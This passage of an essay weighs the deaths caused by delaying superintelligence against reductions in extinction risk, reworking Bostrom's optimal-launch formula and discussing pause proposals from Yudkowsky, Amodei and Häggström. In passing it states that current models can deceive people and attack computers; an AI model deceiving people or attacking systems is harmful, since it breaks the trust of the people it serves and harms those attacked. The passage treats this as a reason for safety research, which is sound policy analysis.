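If AI would end nearly all deaths, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would not extend life at all, the people who die during the delay would have died anyway, so any reduction in risk makes the delay worthwhile.

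The table slightly overstates the deaths caused by waiting, because an earlier launch saves the dying only if it goes well. With a 50% risk of disaster, half of those 62 million would probably have died either way, and the break-even point falls to about 0.4 percentage points.

Obstacles like those Kapoor and colleagues describe could also make a delay less harmful. If regulators used the year to prepare faster drug trials, some of the benefits would arrive no later than they would have without the delay. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would help even more, since fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom agrees that such a treatment could justify a much longer delay.

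His own formula makes short delays look more expensive than they are. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 62 million deaths among eight billion people is a rate of only about 0.8%, because most people now alive are not close to death.

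Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the formula's optimal launch time is after about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. With the real rate, it is after roughly eleven years, when the risk is about 6%. The death rate would rise somewhat as today's population aged, so a decade is a fairer estimate. Bostrom's more elaborate models also change other assumptions, but his preference for short delays depends partly on the death rate he uses.

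The assumed risk matters even more if the delay lasts the two decades that enhancing people would take. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during the wait, leaving 6.8 billion of those now alive. Someone who thinks the wait would cut the risk from 95% to 15% should expect 5.7 billion of them to survive the launch, compared with 0.4 billion if it happened today. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 5% to 1% should expect 6.7 billion to survive, compared with 7.6 billion today. The first person should therefore support Yudkowsky's ban and the second should oppose it, even though they count the same lives and hope for the same cures.

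### Would a delay make AI safer?

These examples assume that safety improves during the wait. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Algorithms and chips might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. If a pause raised the risk, it would lead to more deaths in every column of the table.

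In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a delay is more useful now than it would have been in 2023. Studying 2023's weak models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn from their failures. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei also hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has personal reasons to feel the harm of waiting.

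He proposed placing outside inspectors in AI companies, then agreeing on limits, first among democracies and finally with other governments. Politicians and executives disagreed about whether any of this needed new laws. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", while Altman and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves.

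In November Amodei announced that, as a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, called this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. If the six waits delayed a cure for ageing by the full 84 days, about 14 million people would die in that time, so the waits would still be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. They would do so only if researchers could find and fix serious faults within two weeks of finishing each model.
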